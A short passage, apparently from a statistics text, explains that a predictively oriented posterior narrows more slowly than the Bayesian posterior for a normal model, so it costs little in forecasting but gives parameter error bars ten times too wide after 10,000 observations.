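The loss is less extreme with continuous data. If the model N(θ,1) is correct and β = 1, the standard deviation of the predictively oriented posterior shrinks like n^(−1/4), whereas that of the Bayesian posterior shrinks like n^(−1/2). After 10,000 observations, the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.01. The extra width raises the predictive risk by less than 0.0001 nats, which is negligible for forecasting, but a physicist using the wider posterior to estimate θ would report an error bar ten times too long. Someone who needs both an estimate and a forecast can fit two distributions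 to the same data, one for each purpose.
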